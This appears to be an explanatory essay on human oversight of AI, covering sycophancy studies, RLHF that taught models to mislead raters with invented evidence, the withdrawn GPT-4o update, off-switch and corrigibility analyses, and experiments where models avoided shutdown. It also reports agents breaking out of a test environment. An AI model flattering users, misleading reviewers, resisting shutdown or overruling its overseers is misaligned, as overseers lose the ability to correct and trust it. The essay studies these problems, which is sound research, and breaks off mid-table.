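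The misleading notes also included proposed next steps, and clinicians rated how much harm each could do. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. A doctor would have had trouble noticing the copying, because the steps appeared as part of the model's own analysis.

Lopez and colleagues found two easy fixes. One was to add a statement to the clinician's notes saying she was not confident in her reasoning. The misleading notes had reduced the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The added statement closed this gap and kept the benefit of the expert's notes. A hospital could therefore add it to everyone's notes automatically, without relying on doctors to know when they are wrong. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating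 potentially fatal steps.

The other fix was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across all models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

### Accepting right corrections and resisting wrong ones

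In another test, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with the models. They counted how often a model switched from a wrong diagnosis after an argument for the right one, and from the right diagnosis after an argument for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched in 100% of the first kind of case and 97% of the second. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched in about 26% and 6%.

Either rate alone is misleading. GPT-4o would rank first in a test of openness to correction and last in a test of resistance to bad arguments. Which model ends up more accurate depends on who is correcting it. The last two columns apply the measured rates to two invented reviewers of 100 cases, 60 of which each model initially gets right. The good reviewer argues for the right diagnosis in 30 of the 40 cases the model got wrong, and for a wrong diagnosis in 10 of the 60 it got right. The poor reviewer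 makes 10 right corrections and 30 wrong ones.

| Model | Accepts a right correction | Accepts a wrong correction | Right after the good reviewer | Right after the poor reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 80 | 41 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 81 | 55 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | 67 | 61 |

A team should want a model that accepts corrections fairly readily if it knows its reviewers are good, and one that resists corrections if they are poor. A team that knows nothing about its reviewers can't use the rates at which these models accept corrections to choose between them.

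Users often challenge a model without giving a reason. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude kept 98% of its right answers to answerable questions when users queried them. But it corrected only 12–24% of its wrong answers, so it kept the right ones partly because it rarely changed any answer.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, worked out when a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" improves accuracy. Write a for the share of answers that were right at first, c for the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after the challenge, and k for the share of right answers that it abandons:

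change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy if a, the share it got right at first, is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Lee tested this on small open models with multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B could reply at length, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. It had started with 66% right, below the break-even point of 76%, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies off after 96 tokens (word fragments), it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. A test that counts only abandoned answers would therefore rate the model higher when its replies were cut short.

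The formula also implies that challenges become riskier as models improve. If the rates stayed the same but 90% of initial answers were right, challenging every answer would lower accuracy by about 8 points.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave frontier models suggestions that contradicted their answers. Half of the suggestions were right. Some came from the user and others from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed the trustworthy source much less often, even when the source was right (27%, compared with 98%).

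Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users too readily. Shapira and colleagues doubt that seeking users' approval, a common explanation, fully accounts for it. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claims still swayed the models about as much as before.

### Training a model to stand firm

Developers who want a model to resist wrong corrections can train it on examples in which it keeps a right answer under pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this training on four small open models with questions from four datasets. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B became 33 points less likely to abandon a right answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a genuine reference note. Training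 the model to resist pressure and accept good evidence at the same time largely reversed this loss. However, joint training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Directly changing a model's internals had similar side effects. Lee adjusted the signals inside Qwen3-4B until it no longer abandoned any right answers, but it then corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%. Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of the connections that support sycophancy in open models, which also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

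Researchers have not settled whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Lee argues that it results partly from short replies. When the models could reason at length, the internal signal that predicted which wrong answers they would correct no longer helped predict which right answers they would abandon. But more reasoning does not always make a model better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, it made GPT-5 more resistant to both.

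### What users notice that models miss

Ignoring users' corrections for safety would discard information the model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good answers to 500 difficult requests, making four versions of each answer. In one type of fault, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing the condition that selects them, so it would delete every account. Two models then revised the faulty answers, with and without simulated user feedback.

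Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted faults without feedback and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. Feedback also helped with complaints taken from real conversations, but those figures are less certain because the AI judge that decided whether each problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on these complaints, though it agreed well with them on the planted faults. The model that planted each fault also wrote the feedback on it, so that feedback was always meant to be right. The experiment therefore doesn't test how models handle wrong corrections.

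Don-Yehiya and colleagues took planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given feedback. They showed an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the revisions made with and without feedback, but did not point out the fault. The judge preferred the fixed revision in only 55% of cases. A developer who used such a judge to select training examples would lose many of the most valuable corrections.

Many real complaints express a preference rather than correct a mistake. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on that complaint would teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes. An AI filter classified only 48% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

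### Random errors and predictable ones

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. Rolnick and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network can still learn to read handwritten digits when random labels far outnumber correct ones. Suppose each image of a 7 appears with one correct label and 20 labels drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, the random labels include two of each digit, so 7 gets three labels and every other digit gets two. The correct label is still the most common, and with enough images the network learns it.

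The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this gives little reassurance about human ratings. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he argued that raters' errors are regular and predictable. A model that learns to predict ratings accurately will also learn to predict those errors, and a system that maximises ratings will favour the cases that people misjudge.

The net detection rate helps show how random errors can be harmless and systematic ones harmful. Suppose training gives an output 1 point if the reviewer passes it and 0 if she flags it. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 70% of faulty outputs and flags 10% of sound ones, so sound outputs average 0.90 points and faulty ones 0.30. The difference of 0.60 is her net detection rate. If her errors are random, training still pushes the model towards sound outputs, but more slowly than it would with a perfect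 reviewer.

Now suppose she catches 70% of faults overall but only 5% of those that come with a fluent, confident argument. Faulty outputs with such an argument then earn 0.95 points on average, more than sound outputs do, so training favours them. Collecting more of her verdicts would reinforce the error.

The evidence on each side addresses only part of the dispute. The digit experiments used a fixed set of images, so the network had no influence over what people labelled. They don't show what happens when a model generates its own outputs and is rewarded for errors that a reviewer misses.

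Yudkowsky offers an argument, not an experiment, and his most alarming conclusion is about a system that learns and maximises ratings perfectly, which no current system does. There is better evidence for his premise that models learn regular errors. Guo's image classifiers often reproduced the answer key's wrong labels, and the simulated robot hand that Lang and Forré discuss earned approval by hovering in front of the ball. But the robot hand learned its behaviour from scratch, whereas developers of language models start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text and usually penalise it for moving far from that starting point.

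In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested that penalty on a model that wrote summaries and was rewarded by an automated scorer trained to imitate human preferences. People preferred the new summaries to the original model's when the penalty was strong, but when it was weak, they liked the summaries less even as the automated score kept rising. The model had exploited the scorer, and the raters could see that the summaries were bad, whereas Yudkowsky's concern is about errors that raters can't see.

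### An experiment with raters who could be fooled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward was based on either ratings of similar arguments or people's general preferences between chatbots. In the other, the model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this substitute because their raters also tended to check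 programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. The raters assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
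|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35% after training. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they did not seem to be trying less hard.

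The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. One supported its wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Their programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same task was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to catch.

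Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled raters far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found bugs in the code which, they argue, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. On the forum LessWrong, they concede that their own experiments are not comprehensive.

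The bugs were in how the models were trained, so the raters' mistakes still show that a model's outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training on ratings has this effect. The comparison with true correctness does not solve this problem, because a buggy reward could be much easier to exploit than the ratings developers normally use.

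### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

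The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says the ratings probably amplified the effect because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment of its own update includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

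Before the release, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it also measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward agreeable answers during training, they will probably reward them in a trial too. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative.

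### Weighting corrections by reliability

A team that has estimated a reviewer's error rates can use them to decide how much her verdicts should count in training. The aim is that sound outputs earn 1 point on average and faulty ones 0, despite her mistakes. With S for her sensitivity and F for her false-alarm rate, these rewards achieve it:

reward for an output she passes = S ÷ (S − F)

reward for an output she flags = −(1 − S) ÷ (S − F)

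For the reviewer in the earlier example, a pass is worth 1.17 points and a flag is worth −0.50. Sound outputs then average 0.90 × 1.17 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 1, and faulty ones average 0.30 × 1.17 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0. Natarajan and colleagues published this kind of correction for noisy labels in 2013.

A weaker reviewer catches 50% of faults and flags 40% of sound outputs, so her verdicts become rewards of 5 and −5. These rewards are also right on average, but each one is mostly noise. If both reviewers judge the same output independently, the team should give her reward about 40 to 100 times less weight than the better reviewer's.

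A model can also take a source's reliability into account within a conversation. Shapira and colleagues told models how often a source had been right in the past, and the models followed its suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher. They tested this only in prompts, so the result does not show that training on weighted corrections works.

Weighting corrects for a reviewer's average error rates but not her specific weaknesses. If she passes 95% of fluent mistakes, each earns an average of 0.95 × 1.17 − 0.05 × 0.50 = 1.08 points, more than a sound output earns. A team could estimate her error rates separately for each kind of fault, but it must first know which kinds to look for. The rates also change as the model learns. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a team that measured its raters only before training would have believed that they caught 59% of wrong answers,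 when after training they caught 35%.

### Collecting ratings after the consequences are known

Someone asks a shopping assistant whether a camera fits her old lenses, hears that it does and gives the answer five stars. When the camera arrives, the lenses don't fit. If the developer had asked for her rating a week later, it would have been much lower. OpenAI said in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

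In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a way to use such delayed ratings, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences is slow, so a language model simulates what would probably happen if the user followed the advice, and the rater takes that outcome into account when judging the advice. In their user study, people advised by a model trained this way achieved their goals more often than those advised by a model trained on immediate ratings.

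The simulation can be wrong, and then the rater judges the advice by consequences that would never have happened. If the simulation contains the same error as the advice, such as treating the lenses as a fit when they aren't, the simulated outcome won't reveal it. Waiting for real consequences avoids this problem but loses many ratings, because few people come back to rate an answer from last week. Those who do may be unusually angry or pleased.

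Hindsight also doesn't help when the person never discovers the harm. A woman whose scan was wrongly reported as normal may be content with the result for years. Judging advice in hindsight also rewards luck, because sound advice sometimes turns out badly. Luck can average out over many cases, but only if the team is equally likely to rate the cases of lucky and unlucky users.

### Rewarding outcomes instead of opinions

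When an outcome is known soon enough, developers can base the reward on it instead of on the reviewer's opinion. For example, they can reward a model for writing a program that works, or score its forecasts against what happens. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models improved at the task and misled raters less.

The same research also shows how an outcome check can fail when it tests too little. The programming reward was an automatic check that used only two simple tests, compared with an average of 34 in the full benchmark. Approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. Faulty test suites have the same weakness, and models exploit it much more in training than in evaluation because they get many attempts to find what the tests miss.

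Outcomes also measure only part of what developers want. Tests can show that a program works but not that a colleague will understand it, so a model rewarded only for passing tests may write less readable code. Developers therefore usually combine several rewards, but adding one can weaken another that was limiting a problem, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### Keeping some outcomes out of training

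Whichever reward a team uses, it needs a way to notice if the model is learning to please reviewers without getting better. It can keep a set of cases with known outcomes that it never uses for training. After each update, the old and new models both answer these cases. Reviewers judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the team checks the same answers against the known outcomes. If approval rises while correctness stays flat or falls, the model has only become more convincing.

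Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 400 cases, an update turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points, plus or minus about 4, so the drop is probably real. If the team had tested each model on a different set of 400 cases, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

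The set should include errors that are hard to spot, such as wrong answers with fluent arguments, because reviewers who have become easier to fool may still catch obvious errors. The team must also avoid using the set to choose between many versions of a model. The version with the best score will have done well partly because it happened to suit those cases, so its score will overstate how good it is.

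Some of the worst behaviour of the withdrawn GPT-4o update would have been hard to catch by testing the model against an answer key. The team could have tested whether it agreed with false statements, but not whether it showed an angry user the right amount of sympathy. For questions like that, the release still depends on somebody's judgement.

### Who judges the help that reviewers get

Developers also hope to make reviewers more reliable, for example with an AI assistant that points out possible faults. Critics object that training the assistant to be helpful raises the same problem. If reviewers decide what counts as helpful, an assistant that persuades them can score as well as one that informs them. The approach would be safe only if helping people see the truth were easier than fooling them in almost every case, because training would push the assistant toward any exceptions.

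One reply is that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases. They would reliably reject a plan that kills people if they understood it, so an assistant only has to make the important considerations clear. This is plausible for stark choices but less convincing for technical errors. In the study by Dong and colleagues, all 12 experts accepted a mistake about meiosis, and the difficulty was knowing enough to recognise it.

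Developers can measure how much an assistant helps reviewers without relying on the reviewers' opinions. Jain and colleagues tested their displays by checking whether raters' verdicts became more accurate against an answer key, so they did not need to ask whether the raters felt helped. Developers could reward an assistant for the same improvement, using cases with known outcomes.

The objection then applies only to questions whose answers nobody can check. An assistant that has learned to help on checkable questions might still mislead reviewers on these. Developers can test part of this risk by training the assistant on easy cases and measuring whether it still helps on much harder ones whose outcomes they have withheld. If it misleads reviewers on the harder cases, developers have good reason not to trust it on questions that can't be checked.

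## Who decides when reviewer and model disagree

A reviewer and a model may still disagree after exchanging evidence, and by then somebody may have to act. Error rates can show whose judgement is more likely to be right, but that doesn't settle who should decide, because error rates don't establish who has the authority to act or to stop the system.

Anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator, even without knowing how escalators work. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses this example to distinguish the power to stop a machine from the evidence that justifies stopping it and from the question of whose knowledge counts. The same distinction applied in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, instead of only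 giving answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It didn't need to understand the agents better than OpenAI did, because it had authority over its own systems.

Having the final say doesn't make a reviewer's decision right. If she rejects the model's correct diagnosis, the team should still record a harmful override. She also has reason to take the model's opinion seriously, even though the final decision is hers. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI's output as part of their total evidence, which gives human oversight a purpose beyond the moral one.

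### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent built to serve a person has reason to let her switch it off. The agent is unsure how good an action would be for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow or stop it. If she always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other options, because she stops the action only when it would do harm.

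Suppose an agent wants to install a software update on a company's servers, and its human reviewer can make mistakes. The update has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 points to the company and a 0.4 probability of doing 10 points of damage. Installing it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0.

If the agent waits for a reviewer who is right with probability q, she approves a useful update with probability q and a harmful one with probability 1 − q:

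value of waiting = 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

If the reviewer is right with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4 points. That is 6 points with a perfect reviewer, 4 with one who is right 80% of the time, and 1 with one who tosses a coin. Installing at once is worth 2 points, so waiting is better only if q is more than 0.6.

Reviewers may be better at catching harmful updates than at recognising useful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by giving the person a separate chance of error in each case. If harmful updates count as faults, the value of waiting is 2 + 4S − 6F, where S is the reviewer's sensitivity and F is her false-alarm rate. For the reviewer in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, waiting is worth 4.2 points.

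By this reasoning, some people shouldn't have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within reach of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car.

The calculation depends on the agent's own estimates, though. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is better only if the reviewer is right more often than the agent expects the action to be good. An agent that is 95% sure of every update will wait only for a reviewer who is right more than 95% of the time. If only 60% of the updates are still actually good, it will overrule the reviewer who is right 80% of the time and earn 2 points per update instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that an overconfident agent is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

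### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two robots whose owner sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own aims. One follows every order, while the other estimates her aims from her orders so far and does whatever best serves that estimate. If its assumptions about her are correct, the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round, and better overall if she ever makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the second robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns her aims more slowly.

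An agent may also know something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent with code for deleting a user's files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
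|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she refuses on the old system, where unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on the new one, where it is worth 2. The pair then averages 1 overall. It averages 1.75 if the agent runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. So even a perfectly rational person can do worse by insisting that the agent always ask.

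But the agent could also tell her which code it has. She would then run it only when it suited her system, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone without loss. This weakens many arguments for letting a better-informed model overrule people, since the model could inform them instead. Partial information is less dependable, and in some of their examples, allowing limited communication makes it optimal for the agent to defer less.

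Sharing information doesn't help a person who can't use it in time, as with the millisecond stock trades that Wängberg and colleagues mention. There is also a case for letting assistants such as guide robots refuse dangerous instructions (Mirsky, 2025, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*). If a guide robot refuses to lead a blind man into the road, he can still ask why or switch it off. He has much less chance to correct a robot that ignores an order to stop.

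### When the agent misunderstands people's aims

Suppose a model assigns hospital beds by weighing cost and waiting time, but its developers left out infection control. A nurse orders it to keep a bed empty between two patients. No weighting of cost and waiting time would make that the best choice, so the model treats her order as a mistake and fills the bed. More orders like this will only lower its estimate of her reliability.

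Milli and colleagues found this effect in simulations where a person's aims depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. A robot whose model included unnecessary features obeyed more often and still did better than the one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few.

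Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys, say, the first ten orders and checks whether an estimate of the person's aims based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. If its model is sound, the actions will nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

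In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the trial can miss a fault in the robot's software. If the robot can't tell two orders apart, it will seem to predict both perfectly while always carrying out the worse one. If the better order is to shut down, the robot will pass the trial and then permanently ignore that order.

Carey also gives an example of a programming error. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's formula makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54 and take it whatever she says. In half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, she loses 50. That lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than she can gain when the system works.

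A shutdown command changes nothing if the system decides whether to follow it, because the faulty formula still scores the risky action higher. If the developers hard-code the system to obey the command, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9.

### Keeping the power to stop separate

According to the summary of research in *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent has less reason to defer to a person if the person is irrational, if the agent is overconfident, or if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. An agent that defers only when its own calculation favours deferring may therefore resist being stopped because of the same error that made the stop necessary. Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.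 The module also has to be hard to avoid. In another version of his example, the faulty system bypasses the point at which the person can stop it, and the losses return.

Thorstad (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger, so an agent that cares about people's aims should become more willing to comply when it hears one. This is persuasive for an agent that understands those aims roughly correctly, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty system, which prefers the risky action whatever it learns from the person.

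Thorstad also points out that some safety designs reduce performance. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In his example, an agent can press a button for extra time to collect more coins, but after this training it presses it only half the time. A separate stop mechanism doesn't reduce performance while nobody uses it, although unnecessary stops do.

Telling a model to accept shutdown is a weaker safeguard. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. GPT-5, Grok 4 and o3 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Instructing them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad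 reasonably doubts that the experiment predicts behaviour in a catastrophe, but a safeguard that depends on the exact wording of an instruction shouldn't be the only one.

A stop mechanism also needs somebody with permission to use it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases such as deepfakes and fraud where a stop had been possible, the main thing missing was clear authority, while with vehicles and robots it was the technical means to stop them. The database collects harms, so it probably under-represents systems that somebody stopped early. Even so, a team can make authority clear by naming the people who may stop its system.

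*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites Carey and Everitt's requirements that a system keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help, and that the shutdown itself do no harm.

A more accurate model can still decide routine cases. When a team routes cases to a model because its measured outcomes are better, people have delegated those decisions and can take them back. The objection is to a model taking over a decision based on its own assessment that the reviewer is wrong.

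### Recording dissent, asking again and waiting

In the cases that people still decide, the model can influence the decision. Suppose the agent from the off-switch example proposes 100 updates, 60 useful and 40 harmful. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time approves 48 useful updates and 8 harmful ones, which earns 400 points. She rejects the other 44, including 12 useful ones. The agent objects to 15 of her rejections and is right about 9 of them.

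| What happens after an objection | Points | Useful updates rejected for good | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent records its dissent and her decision stands | 400 | 12 | No delay, but every mistaken rejection stands |
| A second reviewer decides, also right 80% of the time | 460 | About 5 | 15 extra reviews, and about one more harmful update |
| The team waits until other companies' experience shows which updates work | 490, minus the cost of delay | 3 | 9 useful updates arrive late |
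| The agent overrules her | 430 | 3 | 6 more harmful updates |

Recording the agent's dissent takes the least effort of these arrangements, but it is also the easiest to ignore. It produces little evidence unless someone finds out what the rejected updates would have done, so the team should try some of them on an isolated test machine. If the agent's objections repeatedly turn out to be right for one kind of update, the team has grounds to let the agent decide on updates of that kind.

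A second review reverses most of the mistaken rejections that the agent spotted, as long as the second reviewer doesn't share the first one's misconceptions. In this example, 15 second reviews gain 60 points, so they are worthwhile if the burden of each review, including the delay, is less than 4 points. The agent has to be selective, because if it objected to all 44 rejections, the second reviewer would wrongly approve some harmful updates and the total gain would be only 32 points.

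Waiting for an outcome corrects the most mistakes, but it is better than a second review only if the delay loses less than about 3.3 points per useful update, not counting the burden of the reviews. Waiting is a poor choice for an update that closes a security hole attackers are already using. For urgent cases, the team should decide in advance how long a dispute may last and what happens when time runs out.

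Keeping the decision with people can lose points. If the agent objected to 12 rejections and was right about 11, letting it overrule the reviewer would earn 500 points, while a second review would earn 486. But if a fault made it object to every rejection, letting it overrule her would earn only 200 points, while a second review would earn 432. Giving up 14 points to avoid a possible loss of 232 is sensible unless the team has strong evidence that such faults are very rare.

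Asking people also takes up their time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes both asking and overseeing. In its model, the agent never asks when the person wouldn't step in. This saves effort but again relies on the agent's estimate of the person. An agent that underestimates her would stop raising objections she might have accepted. A team can limit how many objections go to a second reviewer and still have the agent record all of them.

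A disputed update can wait while people argue about it, but if the dispute is about stopping a system that may be doing damage, the system should stay off until someone with authority restarts it. Unjustified stops will last longer under this rule, so the team should say beforehand what evidence would allow a restart.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected publicly that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July.

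## Using outcomes to correct the reviewers

When people decide the disputed cases, their mistakes limit how accurate the whole system can be. Outcome feedback means telling a person or a model afterwards what the right answer was. A team can use the same outcomes to train both its model and its reviewers, but often nobody passes them on to the reviewers. For example, a radiologist who dismisses an alert about a patient may never hear that another hospital found cancer in that patient two years later.

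### What a reviewer needs in order to learn

Drawing on earlier research on judgement, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that people learn from feedback if it is accurate and prompt, and if something they can observe in the case predicts the answer.

When teams present a senior colleague's opinion as the right answer, reviewers learn to agree with the colleague, which makes them less accurate. True outcomes can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of a New York doctor who felt patients' tongues to diagnose typhoid early, and whose predictions kept coming true because his fingers carried the infection from mouth to mouth. More commonly, reviewers get one-sided feedback. A radiologist who gets biopsy results only for the women she recalled will hear about all her false alarms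 and none of her misses, which may gradually teach her to recall too few.

If outcomes take years, a team can test its reviewers on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. In a British scheme called PERFORMS, breast-screening readers examine sets of past scans and then find out what they missed.

The reviewer also has to be able to see a cue. Suppose she checks a shop chatbot's answers about refunds, and the answers given without the merchant's returns policy are usually wrong. She can learn this if her screen shows whether the merchant supplied a policy. If she sees only the answers, she can learn that some are wrong but not which ones.

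Finally, she needs enough cases of each kind. Suppose an automated judge is right about 90% of delivery answers and 70% of refund answers. After she has seen ten of each, there is about a one-in-five chance that the judge will have been right on at least as many refund answers as delivery answers. After 50 of each, the chance is below 1%. A team can collect enough cases sooner by pooling the judge's record across all reviewers.

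### Feedback on her errors, the model's errors and her overrides

When a reviewer gets a case wrong, she should see it again with her blind first verdict, the outcome and the cue she overlooked, because an overall score doesn't show her what to do differently. These cases should include both faults she missed and sound answers she flagged, since a reviewer who hears only about her misses will start flagging everything. She should also see a few cases she got right despite some doubt, so she can learn which doubts were unfounded.

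*Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment on how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, suggests addressing the model's errors with a calibration phase before deployment, in which physicians would work through a library of test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper leaves open how to do this in practice. A library made up mostly of failures would make the system look worse than it is, so the team should include successes and tell reviewers how often the system is right in ordinary work.

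Feedback on overrides is the hardest to give because it requires the reviewer's initial verdict, the model's verdict, the final decision and the outcome. In an invented example, a reviewer and an automated judge each assess 200 chatbot answers, and the reviewer then makes the final decision. They disagree on 50 answers, and later events show who was right.

| What she did | Refund answers | Delivery answers | Total |
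|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode the judge and was right | 10 | 2 | 12 |
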